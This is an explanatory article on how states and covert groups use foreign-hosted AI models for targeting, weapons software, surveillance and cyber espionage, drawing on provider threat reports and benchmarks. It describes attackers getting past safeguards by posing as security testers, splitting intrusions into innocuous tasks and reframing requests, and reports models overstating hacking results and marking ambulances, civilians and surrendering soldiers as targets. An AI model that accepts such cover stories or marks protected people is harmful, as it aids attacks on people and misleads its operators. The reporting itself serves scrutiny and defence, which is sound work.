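# Military and security use of AI models hosted in another country

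## What it means to call an AI model in another country

A state, an armed force or a group working for either can use an advanced AI model without owning it. It sends requests over the internet to another organisation's computers, often in another country, which run the model and return its answers. Businesses around the world buy AI this way. A government without a leading AI industry can use models that it could not build itself, but a foreign company sets the terms and a foreign state can change them.

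A *hosted model* runs on its provider's computers, and the user never holds a copy. The *provider* is the company that runs the model and decides who may use it. A *call* is one request and the model's answer. The *host state* is the state with legal power over the provider or the data centre where the model runs. The provider and the data centre can fall under different states.

### From account to log

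An engineer who wants a piece of code from Claude, the family of models that the US company Anthropic sells, first needs an account with an e-mail address and a means of payment. The provider may also run a know-your-customer check to verify who the customer is, who owns it and what it wants the service for. If her own software is to use the model, she also gets a key, a long secret string that the software sends with every request so that the provider can tell which account to bill. The provider can't tell from the key who is making the request, so someone who steals it, or who goes through a reseller (an intermediary that passes other people's calls to the provider, with or without permission), looks much like the account's owner.

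A customer's software sends requests to the model automatically through an interface called an API. Each request names a model, limits the length of the answer and includes the question with any related documents or code. It can also specify where the model runs. Anthropic's *Data residency* gives the default setting as "global", which means the model may run in any available location. Customers pay 10% more to have it run in the United States. AWS's *Global cross-Region inference* describes a similar arrangement, in which Amazon's cloud business can route requests for some models to commercial data centres around the world.

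In the data centre, chips run the request through the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and produce the answer a small piece at a time. A classifier (a program, often a small model, that scores requests or answers for signs of forbidden use) may stop the exchange. Otherwise, the data centre returns the answer with a usage record, which shows how much text the model received and produced and has a field for where the model ran.

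A customer can store its text in one country while a model in another country processes it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, offers ten regions for storage, including India, but OpenAI's *Your data* lists only three where the company will also run the model locally: the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates.

The company running the model may also keep a log of requests and answers. By default, OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days to watch for abuse, but it exempts customers it has approved. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company keeps no conversation content from its API by default, except for its strongest models, where it has required 30 days' retention since 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some misuse, including state espionage, can be detected only when classifiers compare many requests. When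 a customer reaches Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service or Google's Agent Platform, the retained text stays with the cloud company rather than Anthropic.

An engineer who calls a model in another country gets an answer, perhaps a page of text or a working program, but not the model's weights. She therefore cannot run the model without the provider, and she has no say if the provider alters or withdraws it. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, warn that a state that produces models can have access to them withdrawn in days and without notice. Gupta (2026), in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, raises the possibility that service could be degraded in deniable ways, through slower answers, lower accuracy, or an older model in place of the best one, but does not present this as a documented event.

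### When software does the calling

Software can send questions to an AI model much faster than a person at a keyboard, who might send a few dozen in an hour and has to read the answers. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, one customer organisation on a standard plan may send Claude Fable 5.2 between 4,000 and 13,000 requests a minute, and up to 100,000 requests in a single batch.

Those figures somewhat overstate what a customer can do, because Anthropic also limits the volume of text. It counts text in tokens, fragments that average about three quarters of an English word. On the lowest standard plan, the model can return up to 100,000 tokens a minute, or about 75,000 words, the length of a novel. Spread over 4,000 requests, that is only 25 tokens each, so anyone who wants long answers runs out of tokens well before running out of requests. Monthly spending caps, which run from $500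 to $200,000 on the standard plans, would probably stop a customer from keeping up that pace for long, and new accounts may start with lower limits to guard against fraud and abuse. But all of these limits apply to each organisation separately, so somebody who controls fifty accounts under fifty names has fifty times the allowance.

Software can feed a model's answer into the next request. For example, the model writes a program, and the software runs it and sends any error message back for the model to correct. This can continue unattended. Developers call such a set-up an agent, and several agents can work on different parts of a job at once. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company's own account of a Chinese state-sponsored operation, reports that the attackers' software made several requests a second at its peak and worked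 on several targets in parallel. In one sequence the model worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes, mainly to review the findings and approve the next step.

### Five routes, and what each leaves behind

Calling a hosted model is one of five ways to obtain AI capability from abroad. The five differ most in what the user still has if someone cuts off access.

A user banned from a hosted model keeps the answers it has already given, and these can be enough to continue the work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which is based on the company's own investigations, describes a weapons cell in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the cell had built a simulation toolkit that ran offline without Claude. In Mali, a subscriber who was probably an independent consultant used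 Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, covering roughly 25 million SIM cards. The platform ran on local machines with a local language model, so it kept running after the ban ended Claude's help with the design.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a chosen set of examples, and some providers sell it as a remote service. The customer uploads the examples, the provider trains the model, and the customer then calls the adapted version. If the underlying model is closed, the adapted copy normally stays on the provider's machines, so a customer who loses the account also loses the model. Assembling the examples is often the laborious part, but the customer keeps them and can use them again on another model.

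A user can also rent compute, the processing power needed to train or run AI models, and use it for a model of its own. The compute provider supplies only the machines, so it can't refuse to answer particular prompts. Anthropic found a group in Russia, probably freelancers, using Claude to build software for a drone swarm. The group rented a graphics-processor host to train models for the project. If the rental ends, the user loses access to the machines but keeps any files it has already copied out, including finished model weights.

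Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Researchers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper models. The user makes a great many calls to the other model, trains its own model on the answers, and keeps the weights. A later ban stops new answers but does not affect the model the user has already trained.

Downloading an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can obtain and run, gives the user the most control. The developer cannot recall or patch the weights after releasing them, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out. But the user needs enough compute to run the model, and the largest models need a lot. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights.

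An army would call a model hosted abroad mainly because the best hosted models have been better than those it could run itself. Woodward and Rogoyski report a July 2026 assessment by British and US government institutes in which Kimi K3 got all the way through a simulated company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten. This slightly overstates what a foreign caller would get from the closed models, because the testers had switched off safeguards that an ordinary customer would face. Woodward and Rogoyski also judge that the gap is narrowing.

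### Which border?

"Across a border" can refer to any of four things: the user's location, the user's nationality, the home country of her employer's parent company, or the location of the data centre. These can involve four different countries. For example, a Malaysian engineer in Singapore might work for a firm owned by a Chinese company and call a model whose American provider runs it in a German data centre.

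A provider that checks only her network address will place her in Singapore, and if it serves Singapore it has no reason to object. Addresses are also weak evidence, since many of the users in Anthropic's 2026 cases routed their traffic to appear to be elsewhere. A rule about nationality applies to her as a Malaysian, and would still apply if she moved to California. A US order of June 2026, for example, covered any foreign person, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off the two models concerned for everyone.

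Under an ownership rule, the relevant country for the firm in the example is China. Anthropic adopted such a rule in September 2025. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars organisations more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places Anthropic does not serve, wherever the organisations themselves operate. The example is realistic. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea* cites the Financial Times on a growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore used to get around controls and acquire US technology.

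Germany's only connection is that the data centre is there, but that makes it a host state with legal power over the machines, while the United States has power over the company that runs them. A data centre's location also affects its risk of physical attack. Gupta recounts that during the US-Iran war that began in February 2026, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates that served customers on several sides of the region's political divides.

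### Who is calling

The concealed adversary hides its identity because the provider or the host state would turn it away. Most of what outsiders know about such users comes from providers. Anthropic lists suspected Russian government hackers, the cell in Yemen, a Chinese author of specifications for an anti-torpedo system, and Iranian users who, among other things, compiled targeting material on US naval forces. They gained access through false identities, resellers and disguised locations. It is less clear how closely each worked with a state. Anthropic links the Russian hackers to a group that public reporting had already named, but it could not attribute the anti-torpedo work to a particular organisation. Anthropic chose these cases because they were the most notable, so they don't show how common such use is.

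An armed force can also buy access openly, under a contract in its own name. The provider then knows who is using the model, and the danger shifts to the buyer. Gupta argues that the buyer's state may know the brand names on the contract without knowing what the provider built the system to prioritise or refuse. That state also has little influence over a supplier that answers to another government.

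A civilian firm or laboratory whose results may reach an army is harder to classify. It may give its real name and describe its work honestly. Anthropic justified its ownership rule by arguing that companies under the control of states such as China can face legal duties to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their staff would prefer. This argument concerns what such companies could be made to do, and the announcement names no product that reached a state this way. The 2026 report describes a specific case, a grant application for work on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but they were to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic's classifier blocked the requests, and the company withheld the country's name.

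### Military and security functions

Military functions are the tasks armed forces carry out to prepare for and fight wars: gathering intelligence, finding and choosing targets, designing weapons, buying parts, moving supplies, and directing units. Security functions are the work of intelligence services, police forces and similar bodies, such as espionage, surveillance, and breaking into or defending computer networks.

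Few of these tasks look military when they reach a provider one request at a time. Much of the work is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge or product has both civilian and military uses. The same code can keep a survey drone or a guided rocket level, and the cell in Yemen began with an open-source autopilot. The chikungunya research could have helped vaccine developers. Even the intention behind a request may not show whether the work is military, since a researcher inside a military programme may not know its purpose.

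Purchasing is the clearest case. Anthropic banned a user who was sourcing goods for Russian government and defence customers and had written briefings for a director about routing the goods through a third country to avoid European trade controls. The account's everyday requests were for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers.

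## Finding targets and designing weapons with a hosted model

Targeting means choosing what to attack, finding it, and checking afterwards whether the attack worked. Armies divide it into steps, partly because different people and machines do each one. Van Roo, in *Measuring the Machines that Kill*, summarises the US version, which has six phases, from the commander's objectives to an assessment of the results. The fifth phase contains a shorter sequence (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess). Five broader steps are enough to show where a hosted model helps: collecting information, combining it, identifying the target, recommending what to do about it and, after the attack, assessing the result.

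### What a language model can do at each stage

A naval staff looking for a foreign destroyer first needs sensors, such as satellites, radar, patrol aircraft or perhaps an informant in a port. A hosted model has none of these, but it can read what its user sends, search public web pages if the user's software allows it, and write programs that gather more. This can provide a lot of material, because photographers, ship-spotters and commercial satellite companies publish a great deal about armed forces.

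A language model is best suited to combining the material. The staff may have several hundred reports in four languages that call the same ship by different names, and the model can turn them into one dated table in minutes. It can also list two ships as one by mistake, so an officer has to check the table before acting on it.

A hosted model that accepts images can often tell a destroyer from a tanker in a photograph, or work out roughly where someone took the picture. Large armed forces already had software for part of this. According to Van Roo, before the US military added Claude, it scanned satellite and drone pictures with vision models trained on at least four million labelled military objects. A general-purpose model helps more when the user has no such software.

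The model can then rank possible targets and draft a recommendation, which will read equally well whether the information behind it is good or bad. Public information is most useful against targets that don't move. A photograph of a bunker, an airfield or a fixed radar could stay useful for months, but a destroyer moving at 20 knots covers 37 kilometres in an hour, so the staff can use yesterday's photograph only to decide where to start looking.

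The attack requires a weapon, a launcher and a crew. Assessing the result requires new pictures of the place, which the model can compare with the old ones once somebody supplies them.

According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the US military used Claude inside the Maven Smart System, software from the US company Palantir, and Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. The hidden users in the following cases used the model without such a system.

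### A targeting handbook on the US Navy

An Iran-linked user compiled targeting material on US naval forces from public sources. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, the only first-hand source for the case, lists it among operations the company disrupted between January and July 2026. The user built software with Claude's help and used it to produce handbooks that identified and tracked ships' positions. The handbooks drew on commercial satellite imagery, websites that reveal naval movements, and the identifiers that ships and aircraft broadcast. The user also had a roster of US personnel, taken from the captions of public military photographs, and a catalogue of published security flaws in shipboard equipment.

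This work ranges from collecting information to making recommendations. All of the information was publicly available, and Claude compiled it.

Anthropic says the user had a connection to Iran, but does not name a person or organisation or set out its evidence for the link. The same account developed software for Iranian state systems, including parts of a mass-surveillance platform that combined number-plate recognition with the interception of phone identifiers, so the user was probably not a private enthusiast. Anthropic banned the account and gave its findings to government authorities.

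It is unknown whether any attack followed. Anthropic reports none, but it could see only what passed through Claude, not who received the handbooks. It is also unclear how accurate they were, since a warship can switch off its transponder and a position from a public source may be hours old. The handbooks were probably more useful for learning a fleet's ports and habits than for aiming at a ship.

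### A guided rocket in Yemen

The weapons cell in northern Yemen that kept a working simulation toolkit after its ban had larger plans than the toolkit suggests. Anthropic, again the only source, describes three programmes: a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a stated range goal of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glider, which separates from its rocket and glides to its target at more than five times the speed of sound.

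The members used Claude instead of software engineers to work on the guidance code. They ran several copies at once, each doing part of the work. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all.

The cell then test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, because within hours the members were using Claude to try to work out what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon, but it acknowledges that it saw only part of the programme. It dates these events only to the period its report covers, December 2025 to August 2026. It does not attribute the cell to any organisation, although the Houthi movement has controlled much of northern Yemen for years. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared information about the threat with governments and companies.

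It is not public whether the cell has since found the fault. The 2,000-kilometre range was a goal. A missile that flies that far needs engines, fuel and an airframe that survives the heat of re-entry, none of which Claude could make.

### A drone swarm, and twelve targets in Taiwan

Anthropic says the users in its weapons cases already had the hardware and knew how to work with it. One such group was the Russian drone-swarm team, which started work in mid-May 2026. A model on board each drone could choose a target, with "person" among the categories, and order the detonation with no human involved. The team trained an image classifier on combat footage from Ukraine and used a point in the Donetsk region for its demonstrations. It tested the software in simulation and loaded code onto real circuit boards, but Anthropic reports no flights. The team said the Russian defence ministry was one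 of its funders, but Anthropic could not verify this. Eight of the nine accounts Anthropic connected to the group were used only for ordinary freelance work.

A user in China went furthest with the recommending stage. The user built about 16 software modules with Claude for suppressing an enemy's air defences and took them through 12 versions. The software assessed radars, missile sites and command posts, ranked them by value and vulnerability, and assigned jamming aircraft to them over several days. Partway through, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker, an early-warning radar and major air bases. Anthropic judges the user to be a defence researcher, and account data and flagged content pointed to Chinese institutions including the army's Academy of Military Sciences. Anthropic leaves open whether any Chinese unit has the software or would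 want it.

Two more Chinese cases mostly involved research and writing. The user who wrote the anti-torpedo specification also produced a technical proposal of more than 200 pages, and had Claude criticise successive drafts in the role of a hostile expert. Another user, who claimed to lead a three-person team of defence intelligence writers, collected public information on foreign microwave weapons, including one that had become public only days earlier. The user wanted to copy that weapon, find countermeasures to it and compare it with Chinese systems.

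Anthropic banned the accounts it could link to these users, who had used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models but not the more powerful Fable or Mythos classes.

### Surveillance of people

Police and intelligence services also collect and combine data to identify people, but they usually then summon, arrest or try to recruit them. The table lists the main surveillance cases that Anthropic disrupted between January and July 2026. The company's report is the only first-hand source for all of them, although a 2023 investigation by the journalism network Forbidden Stories described a very similar product from the vendor in the first row.

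| User | What the user made with Claude | Whom Anthropic holds responsible | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder of a commercial platform covering Iran and the Gulf | Profiles of social media users by location, group and politics | S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean vendor, or someone acting for it | Ban came at the pilot stage |
| Operator seeking informants on Uyghur armed units in Syria | Profiles, and recruitment messages in Syrian Arabic | A contractor for Chinese state security (low confidence) | Approaches to people in Syria; no recruit reported |
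| Religious affairs desk in China | Dossiers on Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist, Falun Gong and Taiwanese Christian figures | A state-aligned intelligence operation | Finished dossiers; no action against the people in them reported |
| Three Chinese police and security users | Briefings, protest routes abroad, and the names of 10 citizens for "control" | A city cyber police unit, a police academy student and a state security bureau | No arrest reported |
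| Public opinion monitor in China | Briefings on dissidents and foreign media | A contractor for government clients (medium confidence) | Regular briefings; clients not identified |
| Two Iranian units with 16 accounts | Surveillance tools, and a front end for a shared system of case files | Paramilitary and domestic security bodies (high confidence) | One tool harvested identities from social networks |
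| Consultant in Mali | National phone surveillance platform | Probably a consultant working with state intelligence | Platform in place |

Another user, linked to Iran, built software that profiled hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora. Anthropic banned the accounts in all these cases.

The operator in the Syrian case spoke no Arabic but held conversations in the local dialect for several days, with Claude translating the replies. Anthropic says a single office at the Chinese religious affairs desk now produces thousands of investigations a month, work that once took many teams of analysts. In Iran, one unit had Claude analyse 155,216 tweets and ended up with 39 opposition accounts to monitor.

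The Malian consultant removed the warrant requirement from the part of the platform that writes a dossier on any phone number. The US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented detentions and abductions by Mali's security services, but Anthropic does not connect any specific case to the platform.

### Measuring how well models find people

Case reports show what users tried, but they are a poor guide to how good the model's work was. On the same day as the threat report, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, published measurements. *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) compares several Claude models with open-weight Chinese ones, mainly Kimi K3. Anthropic has an interest in the results because it cites them to support protecting democracies' lead in chips.

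For the first test the team generated social media posts for two fictional protest movements, in Mexico City and Kolkata. In 200 tasks, models had to work out which accounts belonged to the same person and sort the people into categories of interest. The score, called F1, combines precision (the share of a model's claimed matches that are right) with recall (the share of true matches that it finds):

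F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model with 80% precision that finds half the true matches scores about 0.62. Claude Mythos Preview came first on both tasks. Kimi K3 matched accounts about as well on the easy and medium levels, but fell behind where the people were more careful and the evidence was noisier.

A typical task contained about 37,000 words. Anthropic estimates that a human analyst would need two and a half hours just to read them, while Mythos Preview delivered its full assessment in about 11 minutes. No human analyst took the test, so the results don't show how the quality of the model's assessments compares with a human's. Another limitation is that the invented posts had repetitive, artificial phrasing.

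In the second test, models had to work out where 6,000 real photographs from Flickr were taken, without searching the web. Mythos Preview's median error was 37 kilometres. Anthropic compared this with human results from GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess a location from street-level images. Players in the top 0.01% had a median error of 151 kilometres, while good but ordinary competitive players had a median error of 1,714 kilometres. The comparison is loose because the players saw different scenes, though they had the advantage of being able to look around. Anthropic concludes that the best models are approaching superhuman skill at locating outdoor photographs, which seems fair for this kind of task.

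Even so, 37 kilometres is the width of a large city. Mythos Preview placed 23.7% of the photographs within one kilometre, and a user who doesn't know the true location can't readily tell which ones they are.

In the third test, models estimated where 1,697 people lived from a week of each person's tweets, taken from a public collection made in 2010. The median error was about 20 kilometres for the best models, compared with 727 kilometres for always guessing New York City. For 135 people, or 8%, at least one of the six models reliably guessed a location within a kilometre of home. Most of these people had named a street, a campus building or a local venue, but 17 had given only less direct clues, such as slang, local sports teams and transit lines. Anthropic attributed another 23 of the close guesses mostly to luck. It also checked whether the models had memorised the collection and found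 no sign that they had.

The table gives the main scores for location, and for the drone tests that the same team ran.

| Test | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs: median error | 37 km | 47 km | 181 km | 384 km | 385 km |
| Photographs: within 1 km | 23.7% | 23.1% | 18.0% | 9.9% | 16.7% |
| Tweets: median error | 20.1 km | 20.9 km | 21.7 km | 31.3 km | 26.4 km |
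| Drone hits a parked, conspicuous vehicle | 70% | 53% | 80% | 5% | 15% |
| Drone hits a vehicle at road speed | 20% | 17% | 47% | 0% | 1.6% |
| Drone hits, all nine settings | 13% | 10% | 20% | 0.7% | 1.6% |

### Measuring how well models write drone software

In the drone tests, the model wrote flight software for a simulated small drone rather than flying it directly. It worked from a written brief without human help. It had 12 or 15 test flights, and after seeing how one went, it revised its code before the next.

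The first task was to steer a drone into a vehicle that someone had already pointed out. Anthropic found that the models differed widely on the easy versions but hardly at all on the hard ones, because nearly every attempt failed. When the vehicle's colour blended into the background, Opus 5 hit it on 8% of flights and no other model hit it at all. None of the models could reliably cope with camouflage, evasion or decoys.

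A second task was to drop a weight on a target. Every model did well when the target was stationary and marked, and even Kimi K3 came within five metres on 83% of flights. When the target moved, Opus 5 and Mythos Preview came that close on about three quarters of flights and Kimi K3 on 53%. When the target weaved in gusting wind, Opus 5 did so on 28% of flights and the others on 7% or less.

The last task was to reach a destination when satellite navigation might fail or give false positions. Every model except Sonnet 5 could usually reach it with a clean signal. When the signal dropped out, Opus 5 typically ended 15 to 20 metres away and Kimi K3 more than 100. None of the models succeeded in the hardest setting, which combined several kinds of false signal.

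Guidance of this kind makes a big difference in a real war. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the success rate of drone attacks at around 10% to 20% without autonomous navigation and 70% to 80% with it. But those figures are for systems that engineers developed and soldiers tested in combat, and the simulations don't show that a language model's code would do as well.

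Camouflage is also a weakness outside simulations. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) reports that Russian forces have painted stripes on trucks so that image-recognition software, which was probably never trained on images of striped trucks, fails to recognise them.

Anthropic regards its scores as a lower bound on what the models can do. The models had no internet, no ready-made software to build on and no engineer to spot simple mistakes, all of which a real weapons team could provide. This argument is reasonable for the weaker models, which often made errors that a colleague would catch. It is less convincing as an answer to the gap between a simulation and a physical drone. The simulated scenery was much simpler than a real landscape, and Anthropic itself says that nothing substitutes for hardware tests. The drone tests also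 had no human baseline, so they don't show how much a model would add to what a competent engineer can already do.

### Do commercial models agree to mark targets?

A model that is able to find a target may still refuse to do it. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) tested whether models would refuse, in November 2026. Vals AI is a San Francisco company that evaluates models for customers including parts of the US government. The company tested 14 models from eight developers in three exercises, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026).

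In one test, researchers created a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine with soldiers, vehicles, villages, civilians and ambulances. They generated nearly 200 views of it, as three types of drone might see it, and asked the models to mark military targets. After a plain request with no cover story, Kimi K3.1 Pro marked at least one target in 79% of responses, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 78%, Claude Fable 5.2 in 73%, Claude Opus 5.5 in 71% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 36%, according to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 6%, according to IBTimes UK's *Claude's Terrifying Drone Warfare Weakness Revealed*.

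The models refused less often when the researchers presented the task differently, so GPT-6 Astra's share rose to 92% and Sonnet 5.5's to 82%. No automatic filter blocked any request in the study.

Some models marked people protected by the law of war. NDTV reports that, in the published examples, Opus 5.5 drew boxes around ambulances, medical staff and 14 civilians in a single scene, and several models marked surrendering soldiers.

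Another exercise asked models only to report whether people were visible below a drone. After some of the positive answers, the researchers showed the model a picture of the aftermath of a strike. Most models kept reporting. Vals AI recorded that, after one such picture, Kimi K3.1 Pro generated a note about humans lying on the ground and then reported another human below. Opus 5.5 eventually refused, but only after its answers had been followed by simulated strikes on four adults and two small children, according to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*.

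The satellite exercise used real photographs from 2024 and 2025 of Minab in southern Iran, where a primary school stands beside a military compound. A US strike hit the school on 28 February 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*, the pictures showed a wall between the school and the compound. When asked for military targets, Opus 5.5 marked the school in 22 of 32 trials, or 69%, at least twice the rate of any other company's model. OpenAI's three models never marked it. With only 32 trials, Opus 5.5's underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 80%.

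How often models mark targets on satellite pictures has changed quickly, in both directions. NDTV reports that Claude Opus 4.5, a late 2025 version, marked at least one target in 6% of responses, while Opus 5.5 did so in 92%. Over the same period, the share for Grok, from the US company xAI, fell from 44% to 13%. The researchers link Claude's increase to the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, which sets out how Claude should behave, because it dropped an earlier emphasis on peacefulness. They may be right, but the two Claude models differ in many other ways, and the study did not isolate the cause.

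These shares measure whether a model agrees to mark something. The study did not test whether the choices were lawful or how a model would perform inside a military system. An Anthropic spokesperson similarly said that the study assessed image recognition, not competence in a real operation, but also called the examples clear breaches of the company's rules. A journalist checking war footage might also ask a model to mark tanks in a picture, so a high share does not by itself prove that a safeguard is bad, though marking ambulances and surrendering soldiers is harder to excuse.

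A drone in flight would have trouble using such a model, because answers from a distant data centre arrive late and small drones have little computing power. According to UA.News' *Vals startup finds AI can be induced to label civilians as targets*, the researchers think a more immediate risk is that such models could label large amounts of combat video to train a smaller targeting model.

The models usually refused when the researchers asked them directly for a decision to strike. Dorsey (2026), in *Testing the Limits*, had already criticised AI companies for setting their limits at that point. Dorsey argues that the companies' focus on fully autonomous weapons draws attention away from the tools they are helping to build now, which select and prioritise targets for a human to approve. The Vals AI results support this argument for commercial models, at least in simulation.

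### Errors in a real war

The strike on the Minab school shows how targeting with AI can fail even for the best-equipped armed force. Iran says the strike killed at least 168 people, most of them schoolchildren, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that investigators found two main failures: nobody acted on a note in which an intelligence analyst had recorded changes at the site years earlier, and military computer systems did not exchange information. IBTimes UK cites a Bloomberg report that blames flawed intelligence, old imagery and too much reliance on AI. Palantir replied that there was no evidence its software was at fault. These reports do not establish that Claude selected the school as a target.

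The pace of the strikes probably made it harder to check suggested targets. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* gives a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Staff who receive suggestions faster than they can examine them have to approve some without examining them or leave some unused.

A covert user of a hosted model would have fewer ways to catch errors than the US military, because it lacks the military's sensors and analysts. This makes the model less useful to a force that needs to hit a particular building, but matters much less to a group willing to hit anything in the right town.

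### Faster work or new abilities?

Analysts who commented on the US Navy case mostly described AI as speeding up an existing activity. In CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*, Nikita Shah of the Center for Strategic and International Studies says Iran uses AI to improve tactics it already had. The article also cites a July 2026 report in which Recorded Future, a company that studies security threats, found that AI had likely accelerated Iran's existing cyber and military capabilities.

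The handbooks fit this description well. Analysts have long tracked ships using public sources, and Iran has its own intelligence service and navy, so it could have assigned people to write such a handbook without Claude.

But speed can change who can do the work. Anthropic argues that people and facilities have often been safe from this sort of scrutiny because analysts were expensive, even where the information was public. An intelligence service with 50 analysts can use the extra speed to watch more people, while a group with no analysts can do work it could not previously afford. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told CBS News that less sophisticated opponents can now follow what the US military is doing, and that it is getting harder for the military to hide.

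The Yemeni cell is the better case for evaluating this argument, because it used Claude for work that would otherwise have needed several software engineers. The cell still had members who understood the hardware, and its one known test appears to have failed. Claude seems to have made up for the cell's shortage of software engineers but not for its other shortages.

Bresnick expects the US military to respond with many countermeasures. One proposal that CBS News reviewed would use AI to create false personas with realistic patterns of life, so that anyone who compiles public traces of US forces also collects a lot of false information.

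## Cyber operations run through a hosted model

A hacker can run a model's suggestion a second later against a computer on another continent, then include the result in the next call to the model. The weapons cell in Yemen could ask Claude why its rocket had failed, but it had to build and fire another rocket to test the answer.

People who break into computer networks do most of the work by writing commands, small programs and deceptive e-mails. These are all text, which a language model can produce and the user's software can then run or send. The target's response, such as an error message or a list of machines, is also text that the model can read. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* describes software that connects a model to ordinary security tools in this way.

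Running a cyber operation through a hosted model has drawbacks for the attacker. Every step that uses the model passes through the provider's computers, so the provider can see much more of a break-in than of a rocket programme, and it can interrupt the work by banning the attacker. The attempts also leave traces on the target's network. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, found in March 2026 that the models of the time were noisy and fairly easy to detect.

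### Thirty targets in 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a Chinese state-sponsored campaign that was the first well-documented case of a model carrying out most of a cyber operation. Anthropic calls the group behind it GTG-1002, and nearly everything known about the campaign comes from the company's own report. The operators chose about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

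The operators connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to mostly open-source security-testing tools. Their software split each intrusion into small technical jobs for several copies of Claude, and each job looked legitimate by itself. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with attacks, so the operators told it that they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

Claude mapped networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. The operators decided when to move from looking around to breaking in, whether to use stolen passwords to get further into a network, and what data to take. Claude also kept notes on each intrusion, which made it easier for another operator to take over.

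Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, meaning the hands-on steps of the intrusions. It based the estimate on the speed and volume of requests and on patterns of activity, but does not explain how it counted. Anthropic could see only the work that passed through Claude, so the true share was lower if the group did other work by hand or with other tools. The estimate also does not measure how often the attacks succeeded, and Anthropic confirmed only a handful of intrusions.

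Claude often overstated its results. Some of the passwords it reported did not work, and some discoveries it presented as critical were already public. The operators had to check its claims, and Anthropic considers this need for checking an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The obstacle is probably smaller than in military targeting, because software can try a password in a second, while an error in a ship's reported position may go unnoticed until someone looks for the ship. However, judging whether a stolen document matters still takes a person who knows the subject.

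Anthropic banned the accounts over ten days as it worked out the extent of the campaign. Woodward and Rogoyski, drawing on independent analysts, say the volume of work and the way the software coordinated it were new. The campaigns known by August 2026 still relied on familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords.

### A toolkit that rebuilt itself

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report described a Russian espionage operation, GTG-20006, that had automated much more than the break-ins. Anthropic is again the main source, although Microsoft had described one of the group's methods in July. Anthropic's attribution is consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for hackers whom Western governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

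Unlike GTG-1002, which had mostly used other people's tools, GTG-20006 had its own malware for Windows computers and phones. Defenders usually update security products to recognise new malware, and attackers then have to spend time writing a replacement. GTG-20006 gave this work to AI agents, which checked whether security products had begun to detect its malware and, if so, altered and rebuilt it until it was no longer detected. Other automated workflows registered web addresses, set up servers, sent deceptive e-mails and watched for victims. The human operator stepped in mainly to refine their instructions.

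Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted the burden of this contest back onto defenders, "at least in theory". The caution is sensible because Anthropic gives no figures for how quickly the agents rebuilt a tool or how long the new version went unnoticed, and defenders can also monitor what malware does once it is running, which is harder to disguise.

The group planned, scouted or carried out operations against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic's count includes organisations that the group may only have planned to attack, although CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes the campaign as having hit all of them. Anthropic reports that the group stole e-mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute, and more than 300,000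 identity records from a North African government authority. The group also broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and searched for guests connected with Ukraine.

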